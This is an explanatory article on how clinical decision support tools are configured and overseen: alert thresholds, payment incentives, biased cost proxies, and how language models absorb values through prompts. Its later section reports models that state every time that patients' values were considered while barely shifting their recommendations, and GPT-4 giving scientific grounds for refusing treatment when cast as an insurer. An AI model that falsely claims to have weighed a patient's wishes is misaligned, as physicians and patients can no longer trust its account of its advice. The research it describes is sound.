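# Physician oversight of AI clinical decision support: who sets the rules, and whether the advice serves patients or payment

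## What clinical decision support is and who shapes its advice

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Older forms include warnings that two drugs interact and reminders that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test. Newer forms estimate a patient's chance of dying within the year or answer treatment questions typed in ordinary language. Most of these tools leave the decision to a physician. In physician review, the physician accepts, changes or rejects the advice before it takes effect. An override is a decision not to follow the advice.

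Many people use "clinical decision support" to mean more than advice about one patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some medical software, repeats an older federal list in its industry guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). That list also includes documentation templates, clinical guidelines and general reference material. The narrower meaning suits questions of oversight better, because advice about one patient is where an error or a commercial interest can affect treatment.

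### One alert, from blood test to prescription

Kidneys clear many drugs from the blood. When they work poorly, an ordinary dose can build up to a harmful level, and prescribers often fail to allow for this. The review *Antimicrobial Stewardship at Transitions of Care to Outpatient Settings* cites a count of 1,464 antibiotic prescriptions for outpatients with chronic kidney disease, of which about 64% exceeded the right dose. In the Dutch study *Adherence with Dosing Guideline in Patients with Impaired Renal Function*, prescribers followed the national dosing guideline at hospital discharge only 53.9% of the time, and most of the lapses could have caused at least moderate discomfort or worsened the patient's condition. Printing estimated kidney function on the laboratory report may not be enough. The Dutch study found better adherence where the estimate appeared, but the antibiotic review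 found no substantial improvement from automatic reporting. This is the argument for warning prescribers as they order the drug.

Suppose a physician orders metformin, a common diabetes drug, for a 78-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg. The software retrieves her age, sex, weight and latest blood creatinine, which is 1.4 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove, so a high level suggests poor filtering. A standard formula turns these values into creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clean each minute:

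clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for a woman

For this patient, the result is about 31 mL/min. The software then applies a written rule that shows a warning if the order is for metformin and clearance is below 50 mL/min. The warning gives her clearance and the limit, and suggests a lower dose or another drug. The physician can change the order or override the warning, often with a typed reason.

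The limit of 50 comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, an older study of three years of real alerts. US labelling for metformin now uses a different estimate of kidney function and lower cut-offs, so a patient just under 50 could set off the alert in one clinic and not in another. Prescribers in the study overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts. The researchers reviewed the records for 289 of those overrides and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's clearance had dipped briefly or was fluctuating.

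That share varies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, reports override rates for kidney alerts between 74.4% and 97.1%, with 27% to 87.5% of the overrides appropriate. A high override rate may therefore reflect careless physicians or a poor alert, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

### Where the advice comes from

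The metformin warning is a *written rule*. Someone chose the drug, the formula, the limit and the wording, and a pharmacist can read the rule and dispute it. The FDA guidance gives many examples, such as software that flags low potassium when a physician orders the heart drug digoxin or warns against certain beta-blockers for a patient with asthma.

A *statistical model* makes predictions using a formula fitted to past patient records. Its developers choose a target, the quantity the model will predict, such as death within 30 days. They then fit a formula that relates the facts in each record to what happened next. For a new patient, the formula gives a probability, and somebody must set the threshold above which the tool recommends action. The FDA's examples include a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker, and another that estimates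 the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A reviewer may be able to inspect the formula, but can't check its weights against a textbook because they come from data. The way to check the model is to compare its predictions with outcomes, preferably in patients whose records were not used to fit it.

*Language models* are AI systems that produce text and can answer clinical questions in ordinary language. A physician could describe the 78-year-old woman and ask which diabetes drug to use. The answer depends on the model's training text, any medical literature the product retrieves, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the product's operator writes and the physician usually does not see. The answer can also change with the wording of the question, which makes such tools hard to test with a fixed list of cases. Feng, Patel and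 colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, point out that most evaluations have used hypothetical or exam-style questions. They based theirs on 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions for medical professionals.

Products can combine the three. For example, a language model might draft a treatment plan, and a written rule might then check the dose. An auditor would have to examine each part differently.

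### How many physicians use AI tools

Estimates of how many physicians use AI depend heavily on what counts as use. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national physicians' organisation, surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of the 1,342 who answered a question about which of 17 kinds of AI tool they currently incorporated into their practice, 72% chose at least one, 19% chose none and 9% were unsure what their practice offered. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, put the share who "use AI in their practices" at 81%, but 72% is the better figure because the 81% includes the unsure group.

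Even that overstates the use of CDS, since many of the listed uses are paperwork, such as visit notes, billing codes and draft replies to patients. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% reported help with diagnosis, up from 12% two years earlier. Participation was voluntary, the answers were self-reported, and the AMA changed its list of uses between surveys, so the percentages are only a rough measure of the trend.

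Later in the year, the West Health-Gallup Center surveyed 1,007 clinicians about AI more broadly. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported that 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had received any formal training in it. In a separate survey of 5,330 adults, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Without a doctor's review, the figure fell to 9%.

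Usage logs avoid the problem of self-reporting, but each covers only one product. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026, during which its monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employed three of the study's co-authors, and that the users included nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as 556,200 physicians. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned topics outside surgery. This is a sensible use of a reference tool, but it means that physicians often ask for advice in fields where they are less likely to notice a mistake.

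### Who can change the advice, and what earns them money

By the time the metformin alert reaches a screen, several organisations may have had a hand in it.

| Party | What it can change | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The drug list, limits and wording that come with the product; a language model's system prompt | Licence fees from hospitals and practices; for some free tools, advertising |
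| Hospital or practice | Which alerts to switch on, local limits, the order of suggested alternatives | Insurers and government programmes, which pay per service, per admission or per patient |
| Guideline authors | The limit that experts recommend for each drug | Mostly their own clinical or academic jobs; the medical societies behind them collect dues, meeting and journal income, and sometimes industry grants |
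| Insurer | The formulary (its list of covered drugs) and its conditions for payment | Premiums and government payments, out of which it pays for care |
| Drug company | The trials and proposed labelling on which a rule may rest; sponsorship or advertising | Sales of its products |
| Regulator | What a vendor must show before selling software that counts as a medical device | Public funds and fees from the companies under its supervision |

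The hospital's influence depends partly on whether it builds a tool or buys one. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University, in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, noted that outside products are appealing because in-house development takes staff time and money, but that they bring their own oversight problems. In the AMA survey, 55% of physicians wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted responsibility for putting it into use.

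The FDA does not regulate some CDS software as a medical device. The legal test for what is excluded depends partly on whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice. The FDA's examples of software that can be excluded include drug-interaction warnings and alerts that report a formulary change and recommend an alternative drug. These two kinds of alert can look much the same on screen, but an insurer's or hospital's formulary committee may have chosen the alternative drug because it works better, costs less, or both.

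### How payment pushes care up or down

The kidney alert might also suggest a repeat blood test and a visit to a kidney specialist, both of which the same medical group can provide. Under *fee-for-service*, the payer pays the group separately for each service. If the test and visit bring in $250 and cost $150 to deliver (invented figures), the group gains $100 each time a physician accepts the suggestion. The group therefore has a financial incentive to use tools that suggest more services, whether or not patients need them.

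*Capitation* reverses the incentive. The group receives a fixed sum for each patient, say $500 a month, whatever care it delivers, so the same test and visit add $150 in costs and no revenue. This favours tools that prevent expensive illness, provided the savings arrive while the group still has the patient. It equally favours tools that discourage physicians from providing care. Lower spending is not in itself evidence of harm, since dropping a useless scan saves money and spares the patient the procedure. Many US hospitals also receive a fixed sum per admission that varies with the diagnosis, a hybrid that rewards extra admissions and discourages extra services within each one.

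A flat payment per patient makes sick patients unprofitable. *Risk adjustment* addresses this by raising or lowering the payment according to the diagnoses on the patient's record. In a simple version, the payment is a base rate multiplied by a risk score. With a base of $10,000 a year and a score of 1.0, the payment is $10,000. If chronic kidney disease adds 0.12 to the score, the payment rises to $11,200. Medicare Advantage pays insurers broadly this way. It is the private-insurance branch of Medicare, the US public programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Insurers may pass part of the money on to medical groups.

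The payment incentive here directly affects what goes in the record, and only indirectly the amount of care. The creatinine results behind the dose warning can also trigger a prompt to add "chronic kidney disease" to the patient's list of diagnoses. The prompt helps her if her kidney function has been low for months, because a recorded diagnosis alerts the next prescriber. But if she was only dehydrated on the day of the test, accepting the prompt adds a false diagnosis to her record and increases the payment.

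*Prior authorization* is a control on payment in which the insurer requires its approval before the patient receives a service. The insurer judges each request by medical necessity, its standard for whether the service is covered for that patient. Prior authorization reduces care because insurers refuse some requests and because the paperwork discourages physicians from making others. It prevents some wasteful or dangerous care, but also some care that patients need. Some insurers now use algorithms when judging requests.

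One hospital may work under several of these arrangements at once, so following the same suggestion could earn it money on one patient and lose it money on another. A financial incentive is a reason to examine how a tool was configured, but it does not show that anyone acted on that incentive.

### Correcting the tool and choosing its aim

Whether a physician can correct such a tool is a separate question from whether the tool has a good purpose. Suppose the 78-year-old's creatinine result is three months old and she was ill on the day of the test. A physician who can see the date, has time to think and is free to override the tool will catch the problem. If the software hides the date or blocks the order, even an alert meant to protect her will do harm.

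Physician review helps much less in determining whether the tool is designed for the right goal. Suppose the alert recommends replacing metformin with glipizide, a cheap older diabetes drug that patients with weak kidneys can generally take. The physician confirms that the clearance is correct and that the metformin limit is the one the clinic adopted. Glipizide is a defensible choice, so she approves the change, as she does for the next 200 patients.

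But whoever configured the alert ranked the alternatives by this year's drug spending. SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of drugs that have slowed the loss of kidney function in large trials but usually cost more, are lower on the list or missing from it. Some of the 200 patients would have done better on one of these drugs. Others could not have afforded one or had a medical reason to avoid it, so the cheap drug was right for them. Cost should be a factor in the ranking, but ranking by cost alone doesn't account for these differences between patients. The physician sees one acceptable suggestion at a time, so she has little reason to suspect a problem. An auditor checking her reviews would find that she had read every alert and that every approval was reasonable. To find the fault, the auditor would have to examine the ranking or follow the patients' kidney function over the next few years.

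## Choosing what the tool should optimise

Every CDS tool has an aim. The clinic that ranked its metformin alternatives by price gave its software one, perhaps without realising it. In a statistical model, the aim comes from the outcome it is meant to predict, the data that stand in for that outcome and the threshold for action. Before any physician sees the tool's advice, these choices have already determined which patients it will help.

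Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who should see a kidney specialist early. A sensible target is a large loss of kidney function over the next five years. To train a model to predict that, the developers need creatinine results from the start and end of the five years, which many patients don't have. Records of past referrals are much easier to find, so the developers may use referral as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target. The model then learns to predict which patients physicians would have referred in the past. A woman who could rarely get an appointment will resemble the patients who weren't referred, so she may get a low score however bad her kidneys are. If the tool prompts physicians only when a score reaches 10%, and hers is 6%, her physician gets no recommendation to accept or override.

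### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known example of a misleading proxy is a commercial model that US hospitals used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to the model for their 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They could see its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients.

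The data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were covered by risk-based contracts, which, like capitation, make a hospital bear some of the financial risk of its patients' care. The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of need and automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent information to the primary care physician and asked whether the patient would benefit.

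The researchers tested the model by comparing patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results at any given score. Yet the model predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

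These results are compatible because Black patients received less care for the same amount of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, average spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. The researchers suggest possible reasons including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and physicians' own biases, but they could not separate these with their data. Whatever the reason, even a perfect forecast of spending would, on average, have ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients.

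In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The difference measures how far the original list was from treating equally sick patients equally, but no working model produced the 46.5% figure. For a more practical comparison, they trained three new models on the same records in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

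| What the model predicted | Share of all spending found in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it was trained to predict. A buyer who compared them only on how well they found expensive patients would have picked the first model, which found the fewest chronic conditions and the fewest Black patients.

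Physicians did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't isolate the physicians' judgement. The physicians were deciding about patients whom the score had already selected, and nothing in the process prompted them to ask about the rest.

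Predicting cost made some sense, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge ten widely used models, including this one. But care management mainly prevents the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and it raises some other spending, such as on primary care. Total cost also includes much that care management can't prevent, such as planned operations. Counting chronic conditions has weaknesses too. A condition counts only if someone has diagnosed and recorded it, which again favours patients with better access to care. Under risk adjustment, it also favours patients whose insurers look hard for diagnoses. Even a perfect measure of illness would not show whether the programme helps the sickest patients most, as the hospital assumed it did.

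The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the work on its own records for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the two teams replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The teams planned to carry the change into later versions, so the 2019 figures describe an old model and are not evidence about the tools hospitals buy today.

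New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the product, on the day the study came out in print. They told the company to show that the model did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", and that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in care. The company was right about cost, but the regulators wanted to know whether hospitals should ration nurses' time by predicted spending.

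In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended its anti-discrimination rules to decision support tools. The American College of Radiology reported in 2025 that organisations under the rule had to comply by 1 May 2025, including by making reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools. It also said that changing priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made future enforcement uncertain. A federal court has since vacated provisions of the rule on gender identity, but HHS (2026) says the core protections remain in effect.

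### From a risk to a recommendation

Even when a tool accurately estimates the right quantity, people may disagree about how to use the estimate. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, gives the example of a standard equation for kidney function. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the equation according to whether a patient was Black, because this brought its estimates closer to directly measured kidney function. But the adjustment raised the estimates for Black patients, which could delay their access to a transplant, since patients can join a transplant list only when their kidney function is low enough. Major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly for this reason. A national task force then recommended a new equation that left out race and balanced accuracy against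 fairness.

The review connects such disputes to medical decision analysis, a method from the 1950s. The method separates the probability of an outcome from its *utility*, a number for how good or bad that outcome would be for the person concerned. A model can supply the probability, but the utility is a value judgement.

The threshold follows from putting the two together. Suppose a patient has probability *p* of having a disease. Treatment gives a sick patient a benefit *B*, after allowing for side effects, and does a well patient harm *H*. The expected gain from treating is

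*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

Treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

*p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is ten times the harm of treating a well one, then *B* = 10, *H* = 1 and the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. More than 90% of patients just above this threshold are well, but treating the whole group still does more good than harm, because the harm to each well patient is small compared with the gain to each sick one.

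The formula assumes that the predicted risks are correct and that *B* and *H* are the same for everyone. The second assumption is often wrong. If a patient dreads the side effects so much that *H* is 2 for her, her threshold is 2/12, or 16.7%. If her risk is 12%, a tool set at 9.1% will recommend a treatment that she would reasonably refuse. This is a good reason to have a physician talk to her, provided the physician can see the risk as well as the recommendation.

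One way to measure such preferences is the *standard gamble*, which Yu and colleagues describe. An interviewer asks a person to choose between living for some years in poor health and taking a gamble that offers the same number of years in normal health, with some chance of death instead. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference. If that happens at a 90% chance of normal health, the poor health state has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1. These interviews take a long time, so analysts often use averages from population surveys, which may not match an individual patient's preferences.

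### What money does to the threshold

So far, only the patient's interests count. Now suppose that whoever configures the tool earns a margin *m* on every treatment, whether or not the patient is sick. If the margin counts as a gain, the condition for treating becomes

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* + *m* > 0, so *p* > (*H* − *m*) / (*H* + *B*)

A medical group under fee-for-service is in this position, and a drug company that sponsors a recommendation has much the same interest. An insurer, or a group under capitation, instead bears a cost *c* for every treatment:

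*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *c* > 0, so *p* > (*H* + *c*) / (*H* + *B*)

With *B* = 10 and *H* = 1 as before, a margin of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 9.1% to 4.5%, and a cost of 1 raises it to 18.2%. Following the formula means treating everybody if the margin is larger than *H*, and nobody if the cost is as large as *B*.

Using these formulas means deciding how much money is worth how much harm, because the margin and the cost have to be in the same units as health. Few organisations would write that decision down, but they can arrive at a similar threshold anyway, for example if a committee tries several settings and keeps the one with the best financial results.

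An example of 10,000 people in four risk groups, with illustrative numbers throughout, shows how this affects patients. The expected benefit of treating one patient is 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1.

| Risk of disease | Patients | Of whom sick | Net benefit per patient treated | Net benefit of treating the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,500 | 110 | −0.78 | −4,290 |
| 7% | 3,000 | 210 | −0.23 | −690 |
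| 14% | 1,000 | 140 | 0.54 | 540 |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 2.30 | 1,150 |

At the patient-centred threshold of 9.1%, the tool recommends treatment for the two highest-risk groups, and patients gain 540 + 1,150 = 1,690 units. Including the margin lowers the threshold to 4.5% and adds the 7% group. Another 210 sick patients are then treated, but so are another 2,790 well ones, and patients' total gain falls to 1,000 units. Including the cost instead raises the threshold to 18.2%, so only the 30% group is treated and the total gain is 1,150 units.

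The model predicts the same risks with the same accuracy in all three cases, so a validation study that compared its predictions with outcomes would produce the same results each time. Physician review would work differently at the two financially motivated settings. At 4.5%, physicians receive 3,000 extra recommendations and could in principle reject them, though each one concerns a patient with a real chance of being ill. At 18.2%, the tool makes no recommendation for the 1,000 patients at 14% risk, so a physician would have to think of the treatment unprompted.

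An auditor can work backwards from a tool's threshold, *t*, to the ratio of harm to benefit it implies, because *H*/*B* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 9.1% implies that the harm to a well patient is a tenth of the benefit to a sick one. At 4.5% the ratio is 1 to 21, and at 18.2% it is 1 to 4.5. The auditor could ask physicians and patients to estimate the ratio before telling them the threshold. If they settle on about 1 to 10 and the tool is set at 4.5%, someone should explain the difference.

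The explanation may be innocent. Hospitals often set thresholds by capacity, as the percentile cut-offs for care management suggest, because they have a limited number of nurses. They may also raise a threshold to avoid sending physicians too many alerts.

### Whether to count cost at all

The 9.1% threshold in the example is not always the right one, and the other two are not necessarily corrupt. Suppose the treatments come out of a fixed budget, and each one uses money that would have bought 1 unit of health for somebody else. At 9.1%, the tool recommends 1,500 treatments. Patients who receive them gain 1,690 units and other patients lose 1,500, for a net gain of 190. At 18.2%, it recommends 500 treatments, with a gain of 1,150 and a loss of 500, for a net gain of 650. Patients as a whole are therefore much better off with the higher threshold, which takes the cost of treatment into account.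 The patients who lose when that cost is ignored are easy to overlook because they are not in the tool's data. They might be waiting for a scan in another department.

This argument depends on where the savings go. In a public system with a fixed budget, they plausibly pay for other patients' care. If an insurer keeps them as profit, the 1,000 patients at 14% risk lose 540 units and no other patient gains anything. The patient's own costs are different because they harm her, and she is the best judge of how much they matter.

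Even when counting cost is justified, there is a strong case against hiding it inside a clinical recommendation. Suppose a patient has a 14% risk, a level at which treatment helps on average. If the tool labels treatment "not indicated", the statement is medically false, and her physician has no reason to question it. If the tool instead shows that the expected benefit is small and falls below the level the clinic funds, he can check whether she has more to gain than the average patient, look for other funding or challenge the policy, and she can decide whether to pay for treatment herself.

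Hidden costs can also be counted twice. If a medical group builds the cost of 1 into its tool and the patient's insurer applies it again when considering prior authorization, the combined threshold becomes (1 + 1 + 1)/11, or 27.3%, which neither organisation chose or could defend.

Physicians who can see the cost component may ignore it, because their duty is to the patient in front of them. The budget would then run out anyway, leaving nothing for whoever asks last. Discussing cost at the bedside may also damage trust. Both concerns are serious, and both support deciding about cost in advance and away from the bedside. An organisation can do this openly by recording the threshold based on patients' interests alone, the threshold after allowing for cost, and the name of whoever approved the difference. Physicians would then apply a published policy instead of haggling over each case.

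The margin is harder to defend, because at 7% risk the treatment makes patients worse off on average. A hospital might argue that profitable treatments pay for services that lose money, such as an emergency department, but these patients would be giving up some of their health to fund them. Disclosure helps less here, since few patients would agree to this arrangement if they understood it.

### The aims inside a language model

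A language model may have no threshold to inspect, but Yu and colleagues describe how values still enter it, from the choice of training text to the rating of the model's answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a team of only about 40 contractors rated the answers. Whoever deploys the model can steer it further with instructions.

Their example is a 14-year-old boy who has always been short for his age, with no known cause. In a growth hormone test, his level peaks at 8, which is below normal by the US cut-off of 10 but not by the cut-off of 7 that many other countries use. They asked GPT-4 to respond to the case as the treating physician, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. Isaac Kohane, one of the authors, later presented a case of this kind in a talk. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to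 answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave scientific grounds for refusing it when told to answer as an insurance representative.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a single case cannot show how often a role changes the answer. The effect still matters because an operator can assign a role in the system prompt. A physician who saw only one of the answers could find it reasonable, as with the glipizide suggestion. The authors regard the ability to steer a model as desirable, with good reason, because it also lets a physician ask for advice that reflects a patient's priorities.

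*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports a pilot experiment on how far models follow those priorities. Basu gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, first with no stated preference and then with statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. Two hospitals using different products might therefore get different advice about the same patient, even though neither had chosen to be more aggressive.

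Every response included a statement that the patient's values had been taken into account, but the models' ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible change (the paper's text also gives 3% to 7%, which does not match its index). Where Basu had predicted a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved that way every time and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time. A small shift may be appropriate, since the evidence should sometimes outweigh a patient's preference. With only two cases, one run of each and no clinician check of the ratings, the experiment can't reliably rank the models, and newer versions have since superseded them. The more useful lesson for physicians is that a sentence acknowledging the patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes affected the recommendation.

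Basu's experiment was meant to supply data for "Values In the Model" labels, an idea from a symposium on AI in healthcare. The labels would disclose a model's default values, much as a food label lists nutrients. They would separate values about individual care, such as risk tolerance, from values about the distribution of resources and the business model behind the product. An openly stated cost threshold separates them in the same way. The experiment measured only values about individual care, and one number per model would not be enough even for those, because GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 on the heart case and 3.0 on the cancer case.

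Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed real patients, which neither Basu nor Yu and colleagues did. Their paper, *Directional AI Advice*, reports a randomised experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in which a chatbot advised patients rather than physicians. In June 2025, the hospital gave a link to the chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked appointments online with participating physicians. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits.

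The chatbot included a caution in 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 58.2% of its replies.

Treatment then shifted in the same direction. Among patients who received the link, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share including a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of these patients used the chatbot, so the estimated effect on those who did is about six times as large. Total spending did not change.

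The researchers attribute the pattern to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer could be sued if a drug harms someone, while patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. They point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. The experiment did not test this explanation, and there are also good medical reasons for a chatbot that cannot examine a patient to suggest a test and be careful about drugs. It is also unclear whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but the researchers could not rule out that others were appropriate.

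A physician made the final decision at each of these visits. The changes occurred mainly among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input and were largely absent among those who insisted on their own authority. Listening to patients is normally a virtue in a physician, but here it also allowed the chatbot's leanings to influence prescriptions.

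## Writing the rules and deciding who approves them

Once a hospital has decided what a tool is for, someone has to turn that aim into instructions that software can follow. Much of this work consists of making clinical decisions that guidelines leave open.

### Turning a guideline sentence into a rule

The coder, who writes the rule, first has to choose a guideline. Guidelines can conflict, as they do on growth hormone, and they differ in age, in the patients they cover and in their authors' ties to industry. The coder should record which guidelines she considered and why she chose the one she did.

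Suppose she picks a diabetes guideline with this sentence, which follows the US labelling for metformin: "If eGFR falls below 45 in a patient taking metformin, reassess the benefits and risks of continuing." Laboratories calculate eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, from creatinine, age and sex. A physician could easily follow the sentence, but software can't run it until the coder decides what almost every phrase means.

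| Words in the guideline | What the coder has to decide | One reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| "eGFR" | Which equation to use | The 2021 equation, which leaves out race |
| "falls below 45" | Whether one low result is enough, and how old a result can be | Two low results at least 90 days apart, the later one from the past year |
| "a patient taking metformin" | Whether a prescription is enough evidence, and whether combination tablets count | Any active prescription that contains metformin |
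| "reassess" | Who does it, when, and what counts as having done it | The prescriber, on opening the chart, by recording a decision |
| (nothing) | Which patients to leave out | Patients in hospice care, and those whose prescriber reassessed the drug in the past six months |

Her choices produce this rule:

```
IF    an active prescription contains metformin
AND   the latest eGFR is from the past 12 months
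AND   that eGFR is at least 30 and below 45
AND   another eGFR, at least 90 days earlier, was below 45
AND   the prescriber has recorded no reassessment in the past 6 months
AND   the patient is not in hospice care
THEN  show the prescriber both results, with their dates,
      and ask her to record: continue, reduce or stop
```

Patients with an eGFR below 30 need a separate rule because US labelling contraindicates metformin for them. A single result below 30 should probably be enough to trigger that rule.

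Waiting for a second low result avoids many false alarms about patients who were only dehydrated, but it delays the alert for a patient whose kidneys are failing quickly. The 78-year-old woman in the earlier example has an eGFR of about 38. The older alert would warn her physician at once, while the one that waits for a second result would not do so until she had another blood test.

Even the choice of equation can change the advice. If she weighed 55 kg instead of 60, the older creatinine clearance formula would give 29, but her eGFR, which does not depend on weight, would still be about 38. A coder who applied the labelling's eGFR limit of 30 to the clearance figure would tell the physician to stop a drug that the labelling allows.

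The coder can start by testing the rule on invented patients at its edges, such as one with an eGFR of exactly 45, one whose result is 366 days old, and one with no results. She then needs to run the rule on past records and have colleagues who did not write it read a sample of the charts it selects. In an invented example, the rule selects 300 of the hospital's 5,000 metformin patients. The colleagues read 50 of their charts and find nine patients who had normal results between the two low ones. The coder can then add a condition to exclude such patients.

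They also read 50 charts that the rule did not select, and find four patients whose last eGFR was low but more than a year old. This is the more serious problem. If the same share holds among all 4,700 unselected patients, the rule misses about 376 people, more than it finds. Fifty charts give only a rough estimate, but reading the alerts alone would have given none. These patients need a different prompt for a new blood test.

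The rule also needs an expiry date and a named owner who must renew it. When laboratories adopted the 2021 equation for estimating kidney function, some patients' results crossed the limit of 45 although neither their kidneys nor the rule had changed. Expiry should lead to a review rather than automatically switch the rule off, because losing a useful warning can harm patients.

### Models and prompts

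A statistical model gives the coder less to interpret, but the hospital still has to approve the training data, the threshold and the action attached to a score. The record of the training data should state which patients the developers included and excluded, and what the model predicts. The record of the threshold should give the ratio of harm to benefit used to set it, or the staffing limit if that was the real reason.

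The action that a threshold triggers deserves as much attention as the threshold itself. The care management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had two cut-offs, and only patients above the higher one qualified automatically, so a mistaken score had different consequences at each. The risk that a percentile cut-off corresponds to can also change without anyone editing the setting. If the hospital buys a clinic with healthier patients, for example, the 97th percentile will correspond to a lower risk than before.

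If the tool uses a language model, the approved design should cover the system prompt, the documents the tool can retrieve and the limits on its output. A limit might require the model to choose from a fixed list of actions, cite a passage for each recommendation or decline questions about children. A change to the prompt, documents or limits can change the advice, so an editor who adds a guideline to the document library has in effect changed the tool.

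Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, tested a way to keep a language model close to a guideline. One model converts the guideline into a decision tree of questions about the patient. A second model reads the patient's notes and answers questions such as "Does the patient have a thunderclap headache?" one at a time. If a diagnosis requires two of three features, the model answers a separate question about each feature, and the software counts how many are present. The software logs every question, answer and branch, so a reviewer can find the step where the advice went wrong.

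The researchers used guidelines for headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. People still had to check the trees, because the first model sometimes miscounted the required features, combined separate assessments or mishandled conditions about time. The team corrected these errors by revising the prompt and regenerating the tree.

For the test, another language model wrote 323 short patient notes. GPT-4o, now an old model, processed each one five times. It caught every patient who needed a referral, but all 99 back pain patients needed one, so a program that referred everybody would also have scored perfectly on that group. Only five of the prostate patients did not need a referral, though the system got all five right.

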